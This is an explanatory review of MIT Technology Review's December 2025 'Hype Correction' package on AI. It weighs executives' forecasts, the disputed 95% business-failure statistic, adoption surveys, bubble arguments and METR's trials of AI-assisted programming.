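# MIT Technology Review's "Hype Correction" package of December 2025: its claims, its evidence and the replies

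## What the package said and which predictions it judged overblown

Hype Correction is a set of eight articles about artificial intelligence that *MIT Technology Review* published on 15 December 2025. Its writers looked back on a year of large promises from the heads of the leading AI companies and asked how far the products had fallen short. The package opens with *The great AI hype correction of 2025*, a long essay by the magazine's senior AI editor, Will Douglas Heaven, that contains most of the general argument.

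The editors wanted the package to show what generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or code) can do today, what it cannot, and what to expect next, according to their Online Journalism Awards entry, *Hype Correction*. They described an industry in "full-on hype mode", with the public hearing that AI would solve climate change, reach human-level intelligence and free people from work. In 2025 some people began to push back, and talk of a financial bubble spread. The editors coined the phrase "hype correction" for the resetting of expectations that followed.

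The eight pieces are:

- Will Douglas Heaven's lead essay, which offers four ways to think about AI at the end of 2025.
- James O'Donnell's profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, built from Altman's own public statements.
- Alex Heath's explainer on the AI bubble, which Heath also carries on the site Sources as *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*.
- Edd Gent's feature on how programmers use AI tools and whether the tools make them faster.
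- Michelle Kim's report on lawyers, whom AI has not replaced and, in Kim's view, may never replace.
- David Rotman's article on the use of AI to discover new materials.
- Garrison Lovely's interviews with advocates of AI safety, which Lovely introduced on the site Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*; most of them were as worried as before.
- Margaret Mitchell's essay on predictive AI, an older and less celebrated branch of the field.

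### Language models, agents and AGI

Most of the package concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next and produce language by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced the general public to LLMs. Later "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and code.

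An AI agent is an LLM working in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the model picks an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until it finishes or gets stuck. Company leaders talked of agents as staff because an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers questions, is supposed to finish a piece of work with little human direction.

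Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Heaven uses the term for a hypothetical technology that can do any cognitive task a human can. Lovely's definition is stricter, requiring AGI to do whatever humans can do "and better". Altman, in a blog post of February 2025, called AGI a "weakly defined term" and required only human-level work on increasingly complex problems "in many fields". A system could meet Altman's definition but not the other two, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

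### The lead essay

Heaven begins with the unkept promises of company heads, who said that generative AI would replace the white-collar workforce, bring an age of abundance, make scientific discoveries and help find cures. He writes that business uptake was instead stalling, and that many projects were stuck as pilots, the limited trials that companies run before wider use. He adds that new models no longer brought the large improvements of earlier years. His main example is GPT-5, the OpenAI model that disappointed many users in August 2025.

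Heaven then limits the charge considerably. He writes that it would be "rash to dismiss this technology just because it has been oversold", and warns that opinion can swing too far towards "anti-hype". He rejects the idea that progress has hit a wall, because research has always moved in fits and starts. "AI is really good!" he writes, pointing to o1 and o3, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and Google DeepMind's image model Nano Banana Pro. He lists Sora 2 among the models that OpenAI shipped in the months before GPT-5, but Altman (2025) announced it in the blog post *Sora 2* on 30 September, nearly eight weeks after GPT-5. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since a strong release after GPT-5 is better evidence against a wall than one before it. Heaven doesn't say how fast he thinks AI was moving. His claims that updates had become smaller and that there is no wall are consistent with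 a wide range of speeds.

The first of Heaven's four points, "LLMs are not everything", is that the hype around language models needs correcting more than the hype around AI as a whole. He considers it "obvious" that LLMs are not the doorway to AGI. He cites Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs research at the startup Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Heaven illustrates this with algebra, where learning to solve a thousand different problems is not the same as learning to solve any problem. He adds that people are quick to see a mind behind fluent language, and that marketers have exploited this. One interview with one distinguished researcher is weak support for calling the claim about AGI "obvious", and other researchers disputed it.

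Under the second heading, "AI is not a quick fix to all your problems", Heaven cites a much-repeated finding that 95% of businesses got nothing from AI, and an experiment in which agents failed at simple office tasks. He warns that the 95% finding used a narrow measure of success and that the agents did far better alongside skilled people. He borrows the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that chatbots beat the average person at many things, such as legal advice or fixing bugs, but not experts. An ordinary user with an everyday question therefore gains a lot, while a company that already employs experts gains less. Heaven states flatly that AI "cannot replace humans", though a few lines earlier he allows that its small effect on jobs "may change".

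Next he asks whether AI, if it is a bubble, might be more like the housing bubble of 2008, which left debt behind, or the dot-com bubble of 2000, which left the cables and companies of the modern internet.

Heaven's last point is that ChatGPT "was not the beginning, and it won't be the end". The field goes back at least to the 1950s, and the origins of deep learning, the technique underlying all current systems, go back to the 1980s. By comparison, generative AI has barely started. Heaven takes Sutskever's remark that the field is back in an "age of research" as good news, and the investor Nathan Benaich tells him that hype has its uses because it attracts the money and talent that real progress needs.

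### The predictions and their first sources

Heaven opens with a list of promises but does not say who made them or when. Most can be traced to a source, though, and the original wording is often more careful than the version in circulation.

The forecast about agents comes from *Reflections*, a post dated 6 January 2025, in which Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, with a material effect on what companies produce. Heaven quotes the sentence with its "may" and judges the results "miles off" it. *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also kept the "may" when it excerpted Altman's post that January. It seems fair to read the forecast as meaning that agents would do enough work in 2025 for companies to notice, although strictly no outcome can refute a "may". Altman's previous sentence reads "We are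 now confident we know how to build AGI", and a chief executive who introduces a forecast with "we believe" invites readers to expect it to come true.

Altman did play down expectations soon afterwards. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 20 January he complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again", denied that OpenAI had built AGI and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". Teasers from OpenAI employees had helped to start the rumours. In February he described a future software agent as a junior colleague that would need "lots of human supervision and direction", and predicted that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024. In June he wrote that 2025 had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". This claim is weaker than his January one because it leaves out any effect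 on companies.

The forecast about programming came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 10 March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Programmers would still have to specify the design and judge whether it was secure. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends on that. Fortune (2026) found the forecast largely true inside Anthropic and wrong for code overall, though it misstated the window as six to nine months. In the same talk Amodei also predicted, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that models would be able to do any remote work within two to four years.

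At a briefing before GPT-5's launch, Altman said that using the model "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. On the launch livestream, PBS reported, he strengthened the comparison to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". Heaven quotes the livestream version and Lovely the briefing version. Heaven also presents the phrase as an example of months of advance hype, although Altman said it in launch week, when customers could check the claim within hours.

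Kim writes about the automation of legal work, 44% of which AI could automate, according to a 2023 estimate. The estimate probably comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), a Goldman Sachs research note dated 26 March. ETCentric's *300M Global Workers May See Jobs Impacted by AI* rounded the legal figure to about 40 percent, and Arab News' *AI could replace 300m jobs globally* gave 6 percent for construction. The economists attached no date to their estimates. They wrote of what AI could "eventually" do "if it delivers on its promise", and called the timing of any productivity boom hard to predict. Such qualifications tend to get lost when estimates are repeated. Goldman estimated that AI could eventually raise annual world output by a one-time 7%, but Arab News reported this as 7 percent "year-on-year"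 for ten years, which would nearly double the world economy.

The remaining promises are abundance, discoveries, cures and the end of white-collar work. Altman's posts cover the first three, with dates for two of them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, he expected systems capable of "novel insights" in 2026 and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Neither was due when Heaven wrote, so Heaven could call them unproven but hardly broken. The closest match for white-collar work is Amodei's warning, recapped that July by the host of the Big Technology Podcast (2025), that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That is much less than the whole workforce, and it is odd to find it on a list of promises, since Amodei had told his March audience that the effect on jobs worried him.

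| Speaker and date | Wording | Deadline | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs economists, March 2023 | AI could automate 44% of legal work | None | No, without a date |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly; "may" and "materially" are loose |
| Altman, February 2025 | "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases" | None | No |
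| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Yes, after a choice of whose code to count |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Yes, with the same choice |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models able to do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | Yes, but not yet |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | 2026 | Yes |
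| Altman, June 2025 | Intelligence and energy "wildly abundant" | The 2030s | Not yet |
| Altman, August 2025 | GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert in anything" | None; it describes a product on sale | Partly, field by field |
| No speaker in the lead essay | Generative AI will replace the white-collar workforce | None | No |

### Promises, money and the other kind of AI

O'Donnell is more interested in what Altman's forecasts did for OpenAI than in whether each one came true. He argues that Altman regularly made promises before there was evidence for them, and that these promises helped the company raise money based on a future nobody could yet inspect. Altman's post of 23 September 2025, *Abundant Intelligence*, is a good example. Without citing any result from cancer research, Altman suggests that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI might work out how to cure cancer, or might tutor every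 student on earth. He says that building too little would force a choice between the two. He then proposes a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and says that news about financing will follow later in the year.

Altman's January request to cut expectations fits O'Donnell's account less well, although it came only two weeks after *Reflections* had raised them. O'Donnell gives good reason to discount Altman's confidence as evidence, but a forecast that brings in money may still be right, so the forecasts have to be judged on other evidence.

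Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, objects to a different distortion, treating generative AI as if it were the whole field. A generative system makes something new, such as a paragraph or a picture. A predictive system takes in data about a case and returns an answer from a known range, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how much rain will fall tomorrow. The difference matters for trust because someone can compare a rain forecast with the rain and count the errors, whereas a generated paragraph has no single correct version and may be fluent but false. Mitchell argues that the excitement over generative AI draws attention away from predictive systems, where she sees the more important advances. The two categories overlap somewhat, since LLMs work by predicting words and people also use them to sort and classify. Still, her essay supports Heaven's remark that the hype around LLMs,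 rather than around AI as a whole, needs correcting.

### Reception

The blogger JL reposted the lead essay a day after publication, with an approving preface about the "sense of relief" among thoughtful technologists and investors. Gent's feature drew 139 comments on the technology forum Slashdot, under the heading *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* The summary there highlighted Gent's finding, from interviews with more than 30 developers, executives, analysts and researchers, that the situation was less simple than it looked. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reissued the lead essay for subscribers as an *Exclusive eBook*, with the same four headings.

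The package was also a finalist in the 2026 Online Journalism Awards, for topical reporting on artificial intelligence by a medium-sized newsroom. In their entry, the editors called Heaven's essay "essential reading" and described the pieces by O'Donnell, Heath, Gent and Kim. They left out the pieces by Rotman, Lovely and Mitchell.

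## Surveys of business use and the case for a bubble

The claim that 95% of organisations got nothing from generative AI comes from a July 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors had ties to Project NANDA, an offshoot of the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the press soon called their work "the MIT study". Heaven and Heath both used the 95% figure. Heath writes that technology stocks briefly plunged because many people took it as the first hard evidence that the hype had outrun reality.

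### How the 95% came about

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA team reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They did not draw a random sample, and they acknowledge that organisations willing to talk about their AI troubles may differ from those that declined.

The 95% figure is derived from a chart that covers general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for one job, such as reviewing contracts. In the chart, 60% of organisations had evaluated a task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. The other 95% therefore includes 40% that never evaluated such a tool, 40% that evaluated one but ran no pilot, and only 15% that ran a pilot without success.

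The success rate depends heavily on which organisations one counts:

| Base | Success with general-purpose chatbots | Success with task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 40% | 5% |
| Those that evaluated the tool | 40 of 80, or 50% | 5 of 60, or 8% |
| Those that piloted it | 40 of 50, or 80% | 5 of 20, or 25% |

The failure rate for task-specific tools drops from 95% to 75% if only organisations that ran pilots are counted. Wiblin makes this correction in a video he presents on the study for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and adds that a 25% success rate is respectable for pilots of a new technology. The study's chatbot figures are also hard to reconcile with "zero return" for 95% of organisations. Challapally and colleagues set those figures aside because they think chatbots mainly help individuals and do little for a company's profit and loss.

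"The GenAI Divide" also defines success in two ways. A note to the chart counts a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says that the team measured returns six months after the pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot measured this way must have finished by the end of 2024, and the results largely concern that year's models. Wiblin calls the bar "insanely high", because a project that broke even or needed another year would count as a failure. But although the chart's definition required a large effect, it accepted a favourable remark as proof. Wiblin's own summary, that a quarter of these applications "rapidly turn a profit", therefore overstates their success.

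The sample is also very small. The chart appears to rest on the 52 interviews, and 5% of 52 is two or three organisations. With three successes, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 1% to 16%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random. The corrected figure of 25% is no more reliable, because it rests on two or three successes among about ten pilots. Elsewhere in the report, tools developed with outside partners reach deployment about 67% of the time and internally built ones about 33%. Any mix of those two rates would be at least about 33%, so "deployment" there must mean something looser than success does in the 5% and 25% figures.

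Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, read the report several times without finding the basis for the 95%. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes Werbach's demand that Project NANDA release its full data or retract the report. In a longer extract from his post, circulated as *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach points out that the interview script included a question about return on investment, yet the answers do not appear in the report. He guesses that the authors were doing their best without fully appreciating academic standards. Raynovich offers a database of more than 130 successful corporate projects as a rebuttal, but he admits that he collected it by looking for successes, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate either.

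The NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) report, which gave AI sceptics their favourite statistic, also promotes AI agents, and this raises a possible conflict of interest. The report blames failed projects on tools that do not remember or learn, recommends agents that do, and lists NANDA's own protocols among the frameworks that will decide which vendors succeed. According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on agent technology, which would give them a reason to make the problem look serious. The report carried no conflict-of-interest statement, though its appendix describes what NANDA builds.

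Heaven does say that the measure of success was narrow, that it concerned bespoke systems still not past the pilot stage after six months, and that it left out a "shadow economy" of staff using personal chatbot accounts at about 90% of the companies. Only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, and nobody measured what the personal use was worth. But Heaven does not mention the 52 interviews, NANDA's interest in agents or Werbach's challenge. He also uses the wrong base when he writes that 95% of businesses "that had tried using AI" found no value in it, since most of the 95% had never piloted the kind of tool in question. The NANDA report suggests that custom AI systems were rare in production in early 2025 and that chatbots were common, but it cannot support a failure rate of 95% or 75%.

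### Whether uptake was stalling

Heaven also claims that surveys "from a range of sources", including the US Census Bureau and Stanford University, found that business uptake of AI was stalling. He gives no figures. The most likely source is The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, which presented Census and Stanford figures together in November 2025.

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 replied each time in late 2025. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used ChatGPT only for marketing could truthfully answer no. The headline rate also counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than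 five employees.

Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group reports that the overall rate on this question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, but the rate still rose 68% in the year to September. The decline was among firms with more than 250 employees. Futurism's *Enterprise, Disengage* reports that their rate fell from nearly 14% in mid-June to under 12% in August. The Economist weighted firms by number of employees, which gives large firms more influence, and estimated a drop of one percentage point to 11%.

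Azeem (2025), a technology newsletter writer, replied that most industries showed rising use and that the swings were probably sampling error. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied only about 2% of the responses, or about 440 per survey, which gives a single survey a margin of error of about three points either way for those firms. Averaging several surveys narrows the margin, so the dip may have been partly real, but it was too small and too short to establish a trend.

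The Stanford figure comes from an online survey by Jonathan Hartley, then at Stanford, and three colleagues, which asks workers, "Do you use generative AI for your job?" Their project page, Generative AI Economics Research (2025), gave 30.1% for December 2024, 43.2% for the following spring and 45.6% for June and July 2025. The Economist then reported a fall to 37% in September. A fall that large within three months is suspicious, because few people who find a tool useful at work give it up over a summer. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a later paper by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), gives steadier figures, with use at about 30% at the end of March 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, levelling off in the second half.

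A similar survey of workers, the Real-Time Population Survey, showed no plateau. About 41% used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year before, and growth in the latest quarter was the fastest yet. The Economist had cited the same survey for daily use at work, which barely changed between August 2024 and August 2025. Allen compares November 2024 with November 2025 and finds a rise of about a third. The data are so noisy that a writer can show either a stall or a surge, depending on the months chosen. The blog post *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* also doubts The Economist's conclusion, partly because its measures are "all over the place".

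In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question to the use of AI "in any of its business functions", so the new figures start from a higher level and cannot extend the old series. They have climbed since:

- Among all US businesses the rate went from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.
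- Among firms with 250 or more employees it went from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, in averages over six surveys that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's data.

Comparisons may soon get harder again because the Bureau has been asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order.

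Payments show the same upturn. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks which of its business customers pay for AI. The Economist reported that the share reached 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off. Benaich, the investor whom Heaven interviewed, reports in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that it had grown to 55.9% by September 2026. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions, Ramp's data omit free tools and don't show how much businesses use AI. "Stalling" was a defensible description of some mid-2025 figures, mostly for large firms, but Heaven stated it too generally, and it did not hold for 2026.

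### The case for a bubble

Heaven writes that without broad adoption, it is unclear how AI companies will ever recoup the money they are spending. Heath's article takes up that problem and finds industry leaders surprisingly frank about it. At a press dinner Heath attended in August 2025, Altman said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and compared the moment to the dot-com boom, when people had also been excited about something real. He expected someone to lose "a phenomenal amount of money".

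Heath locates the danger in timing. A company has to commit to data centres years before it knows what its customers will pay. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in early December 2025, Amodei said that even if the technology fulfils all its promises, a company that gets the timing slightly wrong could be in serious trouble. Heath lists the sums involved:

- Consultants at Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on infrastructure. That is more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.
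- A Deutsche Bank chart showed OpenAI burning through a projected $140 billion by 2029, and Anthropic $20 billion by 2027. Uber, the costliest of the earlier examples, burned about $30 billion before it made a profit.
- Altman told employees that OpenAI hoped to build 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, at a cost of more than $12 trillion at current prices.

Bain's figure is less certain than its prominence suggests. The Economist cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that $5 trillion of spending by 2030 would require about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, a third of Bain's total. Such estimates depend on how much the companies build, how long the equipment lasts and what return investors expect.

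Heath also describes "circular deals", in which a chip supplier such as Nvidia invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's chips. The chips do real computing, but the supplier's own money funds part of its sales, which makes outside demand look stronger than it is. If the AI company fails, the supplier loses both a customer and its investment. Amodei said that Anthropic had made some such deals, on a smaller scale than others.

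Heaven contrasts the housing and dot-com bubbles by what a crash leaves behind. The dot-com precedent is reassuring only if data centres keep their value as fibre-optic cable did, but Heaven doesn't discuss how quickly AI chips go out of date.

Heaven quotes Glenn Hutchins, a cofounder of the private equity firm Silver Lake, for the investors' side. Hutchins argued that almost every data centre has a solvent customer contracted to take all its output, and that Microsoft, one of the biggest of these customers, has the world's best credit rating. This is a good answer to the fear that developers are building on speculation, but the contracts mostly shift the risk to the customer. A contract with Microsoft protects the data centre's owner and lenders, while Microsoft still has to find people who will pay for the computing. The argument is weaker still where the customer is a company like OpenAI,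 which was losing money and depended on investors.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Lovely interviewed for the package, was more pessimistic. He put the chance at 75% that the necessary breakthroughs would come too late to prevent a crash. This is one expert's judgement, and it assumes that the industry needs breakthroughs to survive, though enough revenue from existing kinds of model would also sustain it.

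### Revenue and returns in 2026

AI revenue grew faster than most people expected. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, or a similar projection, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the past year's revenue. The superforecasters whose predictions Todd scored had expected only $90 billion by the end of 2026. In November 2025 The Economist put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year.

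The growth weakens the argument that demand would not appear, but it doesn't show whether there is a bubble. Revenue would have to slightly more than double every year to get from $100 billion to Bain's $2 trillion in four years, or grow about 60% a year to reach JPMorgan's $650 billion. Other companies sell AI too, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. The projected losses may also persist, because an AI company can double its sales and still spend more than it takes in.

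AI's effect on the wider economy has been modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the construction of data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the money went on imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP. He put the total at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

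Rapid revenue growth and small productivity gains can coexist, because an AI company's revenue is its customers' cost. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI tools and its staff finish their work sooner. The firm profits only if it uses the saved time to sell more, or if it spends at least $1 million less on something else. A firm may also buy the tools as an experiment, or because its competitors did, and hardly use them. If every firm in an industry gets faster at once, competition may lower prices, so the gain goes to their customers. Benaich therefore warns that a payment doesn't prove that the buyer actively uses the tools, let alone earns a return on them. Renewals are better evidence, since firms don't usually keep paying more each year for something they think is useless, but renewals show only that buyers believe the tools are useful.

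Direct evidence on returns is mixed. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, which Benaich summarises, nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 37% credited it with any positive effect on earnings. That is far above NANDA's 5%, though the effect may be very small, and more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so McKinsey's higher figure is not evidence of improvement between them.

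Effects on jobs were smaller still, which bears on the promise to replace white-collar workers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their number of employees. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. As with NANDA, the choice of base matters. Only about 18% of firms used AI at the time, so if all the changes happened at those firms, AI changed the number of employees at nearly a quarter of them. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

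The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have more effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Those gains would be worth having, but they fall far short of the abundance Altman described.

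## Experiments and tests of AI at work

The executives in those surveys estimated productivity, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The best evidence comes from programming, where AI tools spread early and researchers can time the work.

### METR's trial with programmers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised controlled trial between February and June 2025. In such a trial chance decides which tasks or people get the treatment, so the treatment is the likely cause of any clear difference in results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on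 average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each task went through the same steps:

1. The programmer picked a real job from the project, such as a bug to fix, and split anything that would take more than two hours.
2. The programmer forecast how long the job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.
4. The programmer did the job, usually while recording the screen, submitted it for review, made any corrections and reported the total time.

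The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In the trial, tasks took an average of 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was forbidden. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts, and the 19% corrects for that. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

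In the recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, which may account for the extra time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that experts on a project gain little from an AI that lacks their knowledge of it. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The 44% of participants who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest, so inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

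Mike Judge, a programmer whom Gent interviewed for the package, read the study and ran a similar test on himself. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. He was a median of 21% slower with AI. Judge acknowledged that one person's tasks were too few to prove a slowdown, but argued that a doubling of speed would have shown up.

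Earlier studies by GitHub, Google and Microsoft, which all sell AI coding tools and so had an interest in good results, had found gains of 20% to 55%. The largest gain came from an experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unrepresentative and probably close to examples in the models' training data. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic assignment and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. These findings don't contradict METR's, because METR's participants worked on code they had known for years rather than on set exercises.

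Gent also found enthusiasts, including a manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who described speedups of up to 90% on simpler work, such as writing tests, and smaller gains elsewhere. Such reports may well be right about particular tasks, but METR's participants were also enthusiastic, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Newer tools and larger projects

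METR's 19% describes the tools of early 2025. Anthropic had already released the next generation of Claude when the paper came out that July. A second trial began in August with newer tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February, from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
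|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither new result rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that were assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so it probably understates the benefit.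 The timings were also doubtful for programmers who ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running.

METR concluded that programmers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The refusals to do paid work without AI suggest that those programmers found it useful, but don't show that it saved them time. Some programmers in the first trial found that AI made their work less effortful, and people may reasonably prefer to use it for that reason even if the work takes longer.

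METR's other measures have had similar difficulties. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. An LLM estimated how long an engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the analyst compared this with the time actually spent. By this estimate, AI made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The analyst treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain is much smaller. People give an agent the tasks it is good at, including some they would not otherwise have done.

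Reports on very large projects describe much larger gains. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits its newest models with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

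All three reports come from interested parties, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. None has a comparison group, and companies seldom publicise failed rewrites. Translation also suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines exactly what the new one must do and its tests catch many of the errors. But nobody types nearly 50,000 lines of working code a day. The Bun project proves that a rewrite at that speed is possible with AI, and this will remain true as models change. It doesn't show how often such projects succeed or how much the average programmer gains. A trial can measure the average gain, but the tools have usually changed by the time it does.

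### Whether AI wrote 90% of the code

Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. For code in general, the forecast was wrong. Gent reports that the heads of Microsoft and Google put the AI-written share at their companies at around a quarter, even though both companies sell AI coding tools and have good reason to use them. In February 2026, a month before AI was supposed to be writing "essentially all" code, METR put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4%. A commit is a saved set of changes, and GitHub is the main site where programmers store and share code. The true AI share was higher, because the figure leaves out other AI tools and AI-written code that people submit under their own names, but those omissions would have to be very large to bring it close to 90%.

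Fortune found that Amodei's forecast largely came true inside Anthropic. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. But Amodei was speaking to a general audience about programming as a whole, so it seems right to count the forecast as a miss. The exception is still important because other companies can buy many of the same tools, so the AI companies' experience may be an early sign of what happens elsewhere.

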